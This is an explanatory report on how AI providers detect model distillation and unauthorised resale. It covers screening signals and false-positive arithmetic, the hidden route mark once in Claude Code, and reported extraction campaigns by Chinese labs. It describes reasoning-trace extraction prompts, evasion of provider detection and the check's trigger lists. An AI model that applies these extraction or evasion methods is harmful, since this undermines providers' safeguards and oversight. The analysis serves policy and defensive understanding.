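# Who gets flagged when AI providers look for distillation, resale and other abuse

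## What providers look for, and what counts as a mistake

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to large AI models through chat apps and through APIs, which let a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Each company sets terms on what customers may do with the answers and where customers may be located, and uses automated systems to screen accounts and requests for signs of a breach. Much of this effort goes into detecting customers who train rival models on the answers or resell access without permission. Critics think the screening mostly catches researchers and developers with unusual set-ups, while capable abusers evade it. The companies think it stops very large campaigns and makes few mistakes. The two sides disagree partly about the facts and partly about what counts as a mistake.

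### Distillation, and why providers restrict it

Distillation means prompting a strong model and using its answers to train a different model, as Toner (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI offers business customers tools for doing the same. Researchers use distillation too. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, an essay by one of the builders of the Olmo models at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, says that Olmo draws on a mix of open and closed models, and that distilling from closed APIs has always been a grey area.

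Unauthorised distillation is distillation that the provider's terms forbid, usually because the new model would compete with the provider's own. Toner calls this a breach of contract. Companies and governments prefer harsher terms, but define them differently. CNAS uses "adversarial distillation" only for extraction on behalf of a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* uses the same phrase for any systematic, unauthorised use of one model's outputs to train or improve another, which could include work by an American university lab. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reserves "distillation attack" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns.

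Providers object to distillation because it gives a competitor abilities for a fraction of what they cost to develop, and because the copy may learn those abilities without the safeguards. For example, a copy of a model trained to refuse help with malware may provide that help. The most valuable output for a copier is the reasoning trace, the working a model writes before its answer, so providers hide or summarise it. The journalist 许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that, in a test by Anthropic, a model trained on the full traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming ability, while one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8 percent.

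### Gateways, resellers and closed regions

A gateway is a server that passes requests from a user's software to a model provider. Many companies run one for their own staff. According to Anthropic's documentation for its programming tool Claude Code, this keeps the provider's key on the server instead of on every developer's machine, and lets the company track and cap each team's spending and log each request for compliance. Other gateways are commercial services. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) explains that these let a developer use models from many vendors with one key, without a separate integration and bill for each. Gateways are awkward for providers because many people's requests can arrive under one credential and from one address.

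A reseller sells access to a provider's models without the provider's permission, often through many accounts. It uses much of the same technology as a gateway (shared keys, load balancing, billing), but the underlying accounts may be fraudulent. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a network of such sellers serving China, where they are known in the trade as "transfer stations". Whether a service is a gateway or a reseller depends partly on whether it has the provider's formal approval. According to *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (EconoTimes, 2026), OpenAI has required its approval since 20 November 2026 for any service that gives other people direct access to its models, but an app does not need approval merely because it builds a model into its own features.

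Resellers have customers in China partly because Anthropic does not sell Claude there. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that governments like China's can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that such companies could use Claude for distillation or military purposes. The policy also bars any firm more than 50 percent owned by companies headquartered in an unsupported region from using Claude, wherever the firm operates. An engineer in Singapore whose employer has a Beijing parent company can therefore put that employer in breach of the terms with a request that would be allowed from another firm.

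### The signals

**Payment and sign-up data.** New Claude users must give a phone number from a supported location and type in a code, according to Anthropic's *Verify your phone number*. One payment card behind many accounts suggests a single operator. In early November 2026 OpenAI began limiting how many paid accounts could share a device or a payment card, according to *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Anthropic has tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters exploit those routes most often, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Many honest researchers also sign up through these routes.

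**Network address.** An IP address gives a rough location and often the type of connection, such as an office, a home or a rented server. The warning signs CNAS lists include traffic through anonymising services and an address that doesn't match the account's registered country. Travellers and people on a VPN can produce the same mismatch. Resellers rotate through home connections and cloud servers that also carry legitimate business traffic, so blocking all of those addresses is impractical.

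**Client software.** Every request carries metadata about how it was sent. Anthropic traced accounts to particular researchers at the Chinese lab DeepSeek by examining this metadata, but does not say which fields it used. A subscription to a coding tool normally carries traffic from that tool, so traffic from other software might stand out. Among the accounts that users reported losing in November 2026, 机器之心 lists those running codex2api, a program that turns OpenAI's Codex tool into a general API for redistribution. A legitimate gateway could plausibly stand out too, if its operator fails to forward the headers (the labels attached to a request) that Anthropic's documentation requires when developers log in with a subscription.

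**Prompt content.** Providers run classifiers, models that sort requests into suspicious and ordinary, and a good part of this work concerns attempts to extract the reasoning trace. Anthropic saw prompts that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and 许 mentions others that asked it to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. Harmless requests can look similar. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists common methods, including asking a model to critique a chain of reasoning, grade another model's answers or generate synthetic data, and says that people also use all of them for benign purposes. CNAS points out that prompts have one advantage as evidence, because a reseller can disguise the customer's name, card and address, but the prompt still has to reach the model.

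**Coordination among accounts.** Cross-account detection means looking for links among many accounts instead of judging each alone. Anthropic gives a sample prompt that asks for expert data analysis with complete and transparent reasoning. The prompt is unremarkable on its own, but when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at one narrow ability, it looks like an effort to build a training set. In the DeepSeek case, the accounts also shared payment methods and kept the same timing. Volume is another sign. In a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese firms, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) tell AI companies to compare usage with the type of subscription and to watch for new accounts that run at their maximum from the start. Coordination is probably the strongest of the signs providers look for, because hardly anyone synchronises hundreds of accounts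 by accident, though a firm whose fifty developers share a prompt template produces a faint version of it.

### The responses

The mildest response is to block a single request. 许 reports that since 24 September 2026 Anthropic has charged for requests its safeguards block, provided the safeguard has a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent. A provider can also answer with a weaker model. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, when a request to Anthropic's Claude Fable looks like distillation, the older Opus line answers instead and the company tells the user. The essay predicts a fair number of false alarms. The American agencies recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers so that the copy learns from worse data, which a wrongly suspected user might never find out.

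The next steps are tighter usage limits, which Anthropic applies to accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning, and identity checks. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* asks for a physical government photo ID and a device with a camera. OpenAI also asks some users for government ID, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says it makes no exceptions.

The most severe response is a ban, on one account or a group of linked accounts. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week in coordinated networks. Banned Claude users can fill in an appeal form. From here on, a "flag" means any adverse decision by a detection system, from a blocked request to a banned account.

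### Counting mistakes

A false positive is a flag on a user or request that was not doing what the system looks for. Three rates describe how often this happens, and people mix them up constantly. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that get flagged. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are guilty. The base rate is the share of all cases that are guilty before any screening. Take an invented provider with 10,000 accounts, 100 of which are copying its model:

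| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the model | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not copying | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

The base rate is 100 in 10,000, or 1 percent. The false-positive rate is also only 1 percent (99 in 9,900), but precision is about 45 percent (80 in 179), so more than half of the flagged accounts are innocent. If only 10 accounts were copying, the same detector would flag 8 of them and about 100 innocent ones, and precision would drop to about 7 percent.

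The unit matters as much as the rate. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks one innocent request in 10,000. A developer who sends 1,000 requests a month then has roughly a 9.5 percent chance of at least one wrongful block that month, and a firm with fifty such developers has a chance above 99 percent. (This treats the errors as independent. In practice they probably cluster, because someone whose work resembles distillation will trip the filter again and again, so fewer people get hit and those few get hit harder.)

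If a provider bans accounts only after many blocked requests and separate evidence of coordination, the share of accounts it wrongly bans may be far smaller than the share of requests it wrongly blocks. But if it bans whole networks of linked accounts, one mistaken link can get every innocent account connected through it banned. Anthropic's figure of under 0.1 percent is for a classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, and nobody can infer a rate of wrongful bans from it.

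### Guilty of what?

Real flags fall on three groups of people, though the invented table has only two rows. The first group is copying a model at scale. The second breaks the terms without copying anything, like a student in China who buys Claude access from a reseller to get help with coursework. The third breaks no rule. The reports that 机器之心 collected in November 2026, which OpenAI had not confirmed, seem to include people from the last two groups: users who had resold free credits or shared a seat, and others who said they had only used the free version to read papers.

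Much of the dispute is about whether flagging the student is a mistake. Suppose that of the 99 accounts in the table that were flagged without copying anything, 60 belong to people who broke some other term and 39 to people who broke none. A critic who counts only distillers as correct flags gets a precision of 45 percent, while a provider that counts everyone who broke its terms gets 78 percent (140 out of 179). The provider's count is the right one for deciding whether it may close the account, since it never agreed to serve the student. The critic's count is better for judging whether the system finds model-copiers, and a company that defends its screening by pointing to stolen capabilities should be willing to give it.

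Resellers make the sorting even harder, because different kinds of users can share one account. Anthropic describes a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Banning such an account is correct if one counts accounts rather than people, but the ban may cut off any number of students along with one person copying the model.

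Adverse selection in detection is the tendency of the flagged group to fill with people who do not hide, because the system misses those who hide well. (Economists use the term differently. In George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, owners of good cars withdraw them because buyers, who cannot tell good cars from bad, will pay only an average price.) If the 100 copiers in the table learn to disguise themselves and the detector finds 10 of them instead of 80, it still flags the same 99 other accounts. The false-positive rate stays at 1 percent, so a provider could keep publishing the same low error rate while precision falls from 45 percent to 9 percent.

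## The view that detection mostly punishes people who do not hide

The complaint about adverse selection became prominent at the end of June 2026, when the developer Thereallo published an analysis of Anthropic's programming tool. *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (2026) showed that the tool had been putting a hidden mark on some of its requests. Thereallo argued that serious adversaries could easily defeat the mark, so it mostly affected ordinary developers with unusual set-ups.

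Claude Code runs on the developer's own machine, where it can read files, run commands and edit code. Thereallo, who was inspecting it for privacy reasons, thinks a program with this much access should be boring. Thereallo may not have been the first to find the feature, since The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026) credits a Reddit user, LegitMichel777, with exposing it. But Thereallo printed the relevant code, so anyone can work out who would have been marked.

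### How the mark worked

Claude Code sends the model background information along with the user's request, including a sentence such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30." From version 2.1.91, released on 2 April 2026, the program could change the apostrophe in "Today's" and the hyphens in the date. A person would see an ordinary date, but a computer comparing the exact characters could recover a short message. Hiding information inside something innocuous is called steganography.

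The trigger was a setting, ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, which holds the address where Claude Code sends its requests. Most people never change it, so their requests go straight to Anthropic. For them, Claude Code wrote the date normally and checked nothing further. A company that runs a gateway for its staff changes the setting to the gateway's address, a reseller's customer changes it to the reseller's, and a programmer who wants to record requests may point it at a program on the same computer. Whenever the setting held an address other than Anthropic's, Claude Code ran three checks.

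It compared the address with a list of 147 internet domains. Schmalbach (2026) decoded the same list in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* and found big Chinese internet companies such as Baidu, ByteDance and Alibaba near the top. Further down were sites that look like sellers or routers of Claude access, such as claude-opus.top and anyrouter.top. The first entry is just "cn". An address matched if it ended in a listed domain, so this entry covered everything under China's national domain, including state universities and the local branch of a German carmaker.

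The program also searched the address for eleven keywords: deepseek, moonshot, minimax, xaminim, zhipu, bigmodel, baichuan, stepfun, 01ai, dashscope and volces. Nearly all are names of Chinese AI labs or their services (xaminim is minimax backwards). A keyword counted anywhere in the address, even inside a longer word. The remaining check was whether the computer's time zone was Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi, the two zones for mainland China.

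A Chinese time zone changed the hyphens in the date to slashes, so it became 2026/06/30. The apostrophe showed whether the address matched the domain list, the keyword list, both or neither. It was straight for neither, curly for the domain list, and one of two rarer look-alike characters for the keyword list or for both. Four apostrophes and two date formats make eight combinations, or three bits of information. One of the eight is the ordinary sentence that every direct customer sends.

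Three bits are too few to identify a person or even a domain. For example, an address at baidu.com and one at claude-opus.top produced the same curly apostrophe. The same block of code also adds the user's email address to the background information when it has one, but in plain words. Anthropic stored both lists in a lightly scrambled form, which kept a casual text search from finding them, and The Decoder found no mention of the check in the release notes.

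Others soon confirmed the finding. Schmalbach compared versions of the program and found a plain date in 2.1.90, the new code in 2.1.91, and the same logic still in 2.1.196 on 30 June. According to AgentPedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained*, the security researcher Adnane Khan found the code in three recent versions and judged Thereallo's report true in every material respect. Schmalbach also found that the code never looked up the user's IP address or checked whether a VPN was running.

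Schmalbach did not capture live traffic, so it is unclear how many marked requests reached Anthropic. Claude Code sent the marked sentence to the custom address, and Anthropic saw it only if the server there forwarded the whole prompt. This uncertainty matters most for the lab keywords. When a developer uses Claude Code as a front end for DeepSeek's own models, the marked request goes to DeepSeek, and Anthropic presumably never sees it. Anthropic would see the mark if a lab ran a server under its own name that recorded its staff's sessions with Claude and forwarded them. Such a server would be a convenient way to collect training data.

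### Thereallo's argument

Thereallo objects to who ends up marked, not to the aim. In the post, Thereallo counts requests that pass through a known reseller's domain and addresses containing "deepseek" as useful signals.

The check ran on the user's own computer and relied on information the user controls. A lab that plans to copy a model, or a reseller whose income depends on staying connected, has the skill to find such a check and a strong reason to look for it. An ordinary developer who sets up a gateway because an employer wants one, or a local proxy to make debugging easier, has no such reason and never thinks of disguising the set-up. Thereallo concludes that the feature mostly punishes the people who are easiest to fingerprint, "normal developers doing weird but legitimate things". Thereallo's list of what could set off the check includes internal gateways, local proxies, model routers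 and research set-ups, as well as resellers.

The argument gets stronger with time. A secret check works best before anyone knows about it, and this one was unlikely to stay secret in a program installed on so many developers' machines. Once it is published, the professionals hear about it within a day and adjust. The people who keep sending marked requests are those who don't follow such news, mostly because they have no reason to. So even if the check caught plenty of resellers in April, a much larger share of the people it caught in August would have been innocent. The same reasoning applies to other signals that a user's device or account reports about itself, such as the registered country or the client's metadata.

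This view assumes that capable people are careful, and they often aren't. The DeepSeek researchers whom Anthropic identified could presumably have cleaned up their metadata. A large operation has to maintain its disguise for every employee and through every software update, and one person's lapse can expose the rest. This check also stayed secret for about three months, and people can't deliberately evade a check they don't suspect exists. The published code doesn't show how often serious abusers escape.

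### Four users

The code can answer a narrower question, which is whom it would have marked. Take four people who have all changed the address setting:

| User | Where the requests go | Apostrophe | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer at a Berlin firm | The firm's own gateway, at an unlisted address | Straight | Hyphens |
| Researcher in Shanghai | A proxy on the researcher's own computer | Straight | Slashes |
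| Employee in China of a listed company | A gateway on the company's domain | Curly | Slashes |
| Customer in Europe of a listed reseller | The reseller's server | Curly | Hyphens |

**The Berlin firm gets no mark.** Its date line is exactly the same as that of someone who connects to Anthropic directly, even though the firm is a very good example of a normal developer with a weird but legitimate set-up. A university in Toronto that runs a gateway on its own domain would also get no mark. Thereallo's claim therefore fails for most gateways outside China.

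There are exceptions, because the keyword search was crude. Minimax is both a Chinese AI company and a decision rule in game theory, and "moonshot" is an ordinary English word. A chess-programming group whose gateway had "minimax" in its address would have got the mark for an AI lab. Someone in Berlin who keeps a laptop on Shanghai time to work with colleagues there would have sent slashes through the firm's gateway. Such cases were probably rare, but they would have been false positives if Anthropic had acted on the marks.

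**The researcher in Shanghai** comes closest to Thereallo's description. A proxy on one's own computer is a normal tool for recording or debugging requests, not a sign of reselling, and the slashes come from the time zone alone. But the researcher is breaking Anthropic's regional terms whatever the proxy is for. There seem to be many such people. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* quotes a research associate who says that Chinese developers overwhelmingly prefer tools like Claude Code to domestic ones, and academics and engineers in China told its reporters much the same. The slashes correctly record this researcher's location but are not evidence of copying. They are also rather arbitrary, since a colleague at the next desk who breaks the same rule but leaves the address setting alone gets no mark.

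**The employee of the listed company** gets both marks, because an address under alibaba-inc.com, for instance, matches the domain list and the computer's clock matches the time-zone check. If the employee moved to an office abroad, the slashes would disappear, but the curly apostrophe would stay and would still correctly identify a breach of Anthropic's ownership rule. It is much less clear whether the apostrophe identifies someone copying the model, because a large internet company employs far more programmers who want help with ordinary code than people who train models, and both groups may well use the same gateway.

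Anthropic presumably had the reseller's customer most in mind. When Schmalbach ran the logic with the listed address proxyai.com and a Berlin time zone, it produced the curly apostrophe and the hyphens. If the reseller passes the prompt on, the request reaches Anthropic under the reseller's account, and the apostrophe could expose that account as a resale account even when its name, card and network address look ordinary. This is valuable evidence against the reseller but poor evidence against the customer, who may be a student or may not know that the seller lacks permission.

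An unusual set-up drew a mark only if it had a visible link to China or to a listed seller. Most people with such a link were probably breaking Anthropic's terms, so Thereallo's word "legitimate" doesn't fit them well. The rest of the argument is stronger. None of the three checks measured copying, and a distiller who worked through an unremarkable address outside China would have sent exactly the same date line as the Berlin firm. The mark was probably quite precise at identifying people who had broken the terms in some way, but it was imprecise at identifying copiers and bad at finding the more careful ones.

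### A mark is not a ban

"Punishes" is the least supported part of Thereallo's claim. A mark is information attached to a request, and it becomes a flag only when a provider acts on it. Anthropic could have banned every account with marked requests, treated the mark as one weak signal among many, or just counted how much traffic came through resellers, which would have harmed nobody. No public data show which it did. A week after the discovery, the security company Malwarebytes noted that Anthropic had not issued a detailed post-mortem. Huxiu's *Claude Code 被曝用隐写术标记中国用户 引发隐私信任危机* (2026) included a Chinese developer's account of mass bans during the same period, but nobody has shown that the mark caused them.

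Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, explained the feature in a post on X that The Decoder quotes. He called it "an experiment we launched in March" to stop account abuse by unauthorised resellers and to protect against distillation. He wrote that the team had since introduced stronger measures and had been meaning to remove this one for a while. Outsiders found the code only in versions from April onwards, so perhaps work on the experiment began before the release. Tu (2026) points out in *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码* that Anthropic did not deny the technical details or explain why it had kept the check quiet.

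The word "experiment" fits the idea that Anthropic was measuring resale more than punishing it, though it would also fit a trial of automatic bans. If the stronger measures work, the date line is a poor guide to how well Anthropic detects distillation now. The remark about those measures also lends some support to the view that the mark had stopped being much use, because a company seldom plans to drop a signal that catches people it can't catch otherwise. Tu describes another defence in the program, a switch in leaked Claude Code source code that, when on, added fake tool-use data to requests to spoil them as training material.

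Thereallo's two complaints conflict over secrecy. The post recommends that Anthropic announce such checks openly and send the result in a documented field, so that honest users would know what the program reports about them. But a dishonest gateway has no reason to pass on a field labelled as a report on itself, so an open check would catch even fewer of the people who hide. If the hidden check mostly caught careless people, an open one would probably do so even more.

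As a compromise, Schmalbach suggests disclosing the category of detection and keeping the details private. Anthropic could have told users that prompts may include information about their route, without publishing the domain list. This would have alerted some resellers and led them to look for the code. But somebody was likely to find it sooner or later, and disclosure would have kept Anthropic from being caught with a tool that altered punctuation without users' knowledge. Schmalbach's option therefore seems better even on commercial grounds alone.

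### Removal, and Alibaba's ban

Anthropic removed the code in version 2.1.197, released on 1 July, the day after Thereallo's post. AgentPedia notes that the public list of changes for that version does not explicitly mention the removal.

Developers disagreed about how much it mattered. The most popular Reddit thread on the subject drew about 1,500 upvotes, but only 73 percent of its votes were positive, a low share for such a popular thread, and the top commenter noted that ordinary software collects far more. Critics replied that the size of the signal did not matter, because Claude Code has broad access to a developer's machine and its users have to be able to trust it. The evidence fits the milder descriptions better. Thereallo wrote that the feature was not malicious. Schmalbach preferred "covert route fingerprinting" to "spyware", and Penligent, a security vendor, concluded that the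 evidence pointed to a failure of transparency but did not show that the mechanism gave anyone secret control of a developer's computer.

Alibaba took the harsher view. Shen (2026), in *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns*, quotes an internal notice of 2 July that listed Claude Code as "high-risk software with security vulnerabilities" and barred staff from using it in the office from 10 July. Alibaba owns the *South China Morning Post*, which published the article, but Baptista and Pan (2026), in *Alibaba to ban Claude Code in workplace over alleged backdoor risks*, confirmed the ban for Reuters through their own source. Caixin's *Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns* (2026) describes a wider ban on Anthropic's AI tools in general. According to Reuters' *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source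 says*, the company told employees to use Qoder, its own coding platform.

Alibaba had other reasons to be hostile. In June, Anthropic had accused it of the largest known distillation attack on Claude, and *Alibaba bans Claude Code over hidden Chinese user tracking* (Stan, 2026) places the ban at the end of weeks of escalating conflict between the two companies. Anthropic's own rules already forbade Alibaba's staff to use Claude, so the ban suggests that a fair number were using it anyway. Those employees were real examples of the third user in the table. Whatever effect the mark had on them, if any, their employer then took the tool away and offered its own product instead.

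On 8 July a cybersecurity platform run by China's industry ministry warned of a serious "backdoor" in Claude Code versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196. According to Reuters, it said the program could send users' location and identity-related identifiers to remote servers without consent. This overstates what the hidden mark could carry, which was only whether the clock was on Chinese time and which kind of list the address matched. The platform may also have meant the email address that Claude Code adds openly to the same block of text.

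According to *Anthropic and China Clash Over Reported Security Risks in Claude Code* (Asokan, 2026), Anthropic replied that users in China shouldn't be accessing Claude anyway. That is a fair answer to the ministry, but it doesn't address the firm in Berlin. The firm broke no rule and got no mark, yet its copy of Claude Code had been comparing its gateway's address with a hidden list for three months.

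## The view that detection stops large campaigns and makes few mistakes

The providers' best case for detection relies on a provider's ability to see all of its accounts at once. No user controls that, unlike the settings that the hidden mark in Claude Code relied on, which a single user can change. In 2026 Anthropic described nearly a dozen campaigns against Claude, OpenAI described one against its own models, and three US security agencies supported the companies' general picture.

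### The February disclosure

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (an exchange is presumably one prompt and its answer). By Anthropic's count, MiniMax was behind more than 13 million of them, Moonshot AI behind more than 3.4 million, and DeepSeek behind more than 150,000.

DeepSeek's campaign was tiny by comparison, but its prompts had an obvious purpose. Some asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric, which made Claude the reward model for DeepSeek's training. A reward model scores another model's attempts so that it can improve. Other prompts asked for politically safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably so that DeepSeek could train its own models to avoid those subjects. Moonshot wanted a broader set of skills, including data analysis, computer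 vision and computer use by AI agents. MiniMax focused on coding and the ability to coordinate several tools.

Anthropic attributed each campaign to a specific lab "with high confidence". It relied on network addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure, and in some cases on other companies that had seen the same actors on their platforms. The MiniMax case is the most persuasive. Anthropic found that campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and later checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Outsiders can't verify the traffic shift, although they can check the release dates.

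The DeepSeek accusation has some outside support. In a separate disclosure to the House Select Committee on China, cited by Just Security, OpenAI described DeepSeek employees writing code to get access to American models. That April, a White House memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, alleged that Chinese campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International. This may be an independent finding or may just repeat Anthropic's figure of 24,000. Anthropic is the only source for the counts of exchanges and accounts.

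### Why the average account looks ordinary

The campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, with 16 million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts. Anthropic didn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but an ordinary developer could easily reach 670 in a few weeks. A coding assistant may send one request to read a file, another to run a test and several more to fix any errors, so an afternoon's work can take a hundred requests. A usage limit low enough to stop the average account in these campaigns would also stop many of Anthropic's paying customers.

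The average number of exchanges per account varied between campaigns. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. The other accounts averaged about 560.

Cross-account detection avoids this problem by examining traffic from linked accounts as if it came from one customer. Anthropic looks for narrow, repetitive prompts and for the subjects most valuable for training a model.

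Pooling prompts from linked accounts makes it much easier to tell data collection from honest use. As an invented example, suppose that 30 percent of an honest developer's prompts ask for fully explained reasoning, against 40 percent of the prompts from an account that is collecting training data. In a sample of 20 prompts, the honest developer sends 6 of this type on average and the collector sends 8. That difference is too small to identify a collector, because about 23 percent of honest developers would send 8 or more by chance. With 20 prompts from each of 500 linked accounts, about 3,000 of the 10,000 prompts will be of this type if the accounts are honest, give or take a hundred. If they are collecting data, the number will be about 4,000, which honest accounts would almost never reach by chance.

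The calculation rules out chance, but the accounts could still belong to employees of one company, so the provider also needs evidence from payments and sign-ups. For example, it would be unusual for a company's staff to sign up under 500 false names with disposable email addresses.

This is also the best reason to expect few mistakes. The developer whom Thereallo worried about may look odd when viewed alone, but doesn't share a payment card and a daily schedule with 300 strangers.

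### The Alibaba allegation and the September report

Anthropic made its next big accusation, against Alibaba, in a letter to the US Senate Banking Committee dated 10 June 2026. According to the letter, as reported in ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026), the campaign involved about 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, identifies the lab as Qwen, which builds Alibaba's main AI models. The public learned of the letter two weeks later through the press, and AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) relies on a copy that Reuters had seen. Congress was considering laws against distillation at the time and Anthropic wanted action, so it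 had a reason to present the campaign as a large one, though that doesn't make the figures wrong.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese labs, again with "high confidence" about who was behind them. Alibaba's was the largest. Its operators added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before answering. They saved the results and used them to train three versions of Qwen.

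When customers sent requests to its Kimi model, Moonshot quietly forwarded some of them to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. It kept at least part of this material for training. DeepSeek did much the same with selected users of coding tools. Xiaomi replayed its customers' old sessions through Claude, and Zhipu (called Z.ai outside China) used Claude to clean up reasoning it had already captured.

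The September figures, together with those from the June letter, make it possible to work out how busy the accounts were:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | about 25,000 | 45 | about 26 |
| Alibaba at its peak | nearly 3 million | more than 3,500 | 1 | about 860 |
| Zhipu, cleaning up reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | about 280 |
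| Xiaomi | more than 400,000 | more than 1,500 | 20 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarded requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | about 6 |

An account that sends 860 requests a day sends one every 100 seconds around the clock, so a simple usage limit could catch it. Moonshot's accounts sent 6 a day, fewer than most working programmers send. The content of the requests didn't help identify the accounts either, because real people had written them for their own reasons, and they would have been as varied as honest traffic. Anthropic must have relied on other links between the accounts, and it says it uses metadata to recognise accounts that belong to reseller networks. The Moonshot case is impressive if it is accurate, because no single account would have looked suspicious on its own.

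Outsiders can't test whether Anthropic's account of the distillation campaigns, including its numbers, is accurate. In the same report, Anthropic describes a network of fake dating apps and lists its web domains and a network address so that other investigators can follow them up. It lists nothing comparable for the distillation campaigns. It may not want to show the labs how it caught them, and it said in February that it shares such technical details privately with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities.

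### Finding a campaign and stopping it

The September report makes a strong case that Anthropic can find large campaigns, but a weaker case that finding them stops them. Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek in February, citing 150,000 exchanges, and then counted more than 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times as many.

Anthropic's two counts for Alibaba also raise doubts about whether detection stops large campaigns. Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges up to 5 June, but its September total for May to July is over 151 million. If the June count was complete, at least 122 million exchanges took place in the following eight weeks, or about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day before. So either the campaign's daily volume more than tripled after Anthropic discovered it, or Anthropic had missed most of the campaign in June. Anthropic may also have let some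 of it run to learn from it, though it doesn't say so. Anthropic did ban one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, but Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

The clearest success in the report concerns Zhipu, which wanted to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the attempt, but they were meant to stop people from using Fable for cyberattacks, not to detect distillation. Zhipu's staff gave up on Fable and turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker protection. This was a partial win for Anthropic, because Zhipu got worse training material from Claude, but a loss for the other company.

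Providers would answer that they never expected to end distillation. According to 新智元, OpenAI says it aims to leave distillers with less data, gathered more slowly and at a higher cost. By that standard, a campaign that has to replace 5,000 accounts is set back even if it continues. That aim is reasonable but more modest than the claim that detection stops large campaigns.

### OpenAI's account and the American advisory

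On 30 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had disrupted a coordinated campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The earliest activity dated from the first week of July, the same month Anthropic was watching DeepSeek do something similar. The operators had manipulated exchanges with the model until it reproduced its reasoning. OpenAI stressed that they had not broken its encryption, got into a database or gained direct access to stored conversations.

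OpenAI was cautious about the campaign's purpose, calling the activity "consistent with adversarial distillation". Someone who extracts reasoning on a large scale most likely wants to train a model on it, but a provider can't see that training, only what leaves its own servers. Anthropic went further in September and named the Qwen versions that it believes Alibaba trained on Claude's reasoning.

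The joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, from the same month, is the least cautious of these documents. The agencies accuse six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". They state all this as fact. In their summary of the accusation, they hedge only about the Chinese government, which they say was "likely" aware. In American intelligence reports, "likely" normally means a probability of roughly 55 to 80 percent.

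For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the American models each company copied from and the skills it sought, but they don't show how they know. Some details look careless. The agencies date DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet the models they say it copied include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and build on, so using its outputs requires no fake account and is hardly an attack. These slips don't undermine the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for details.

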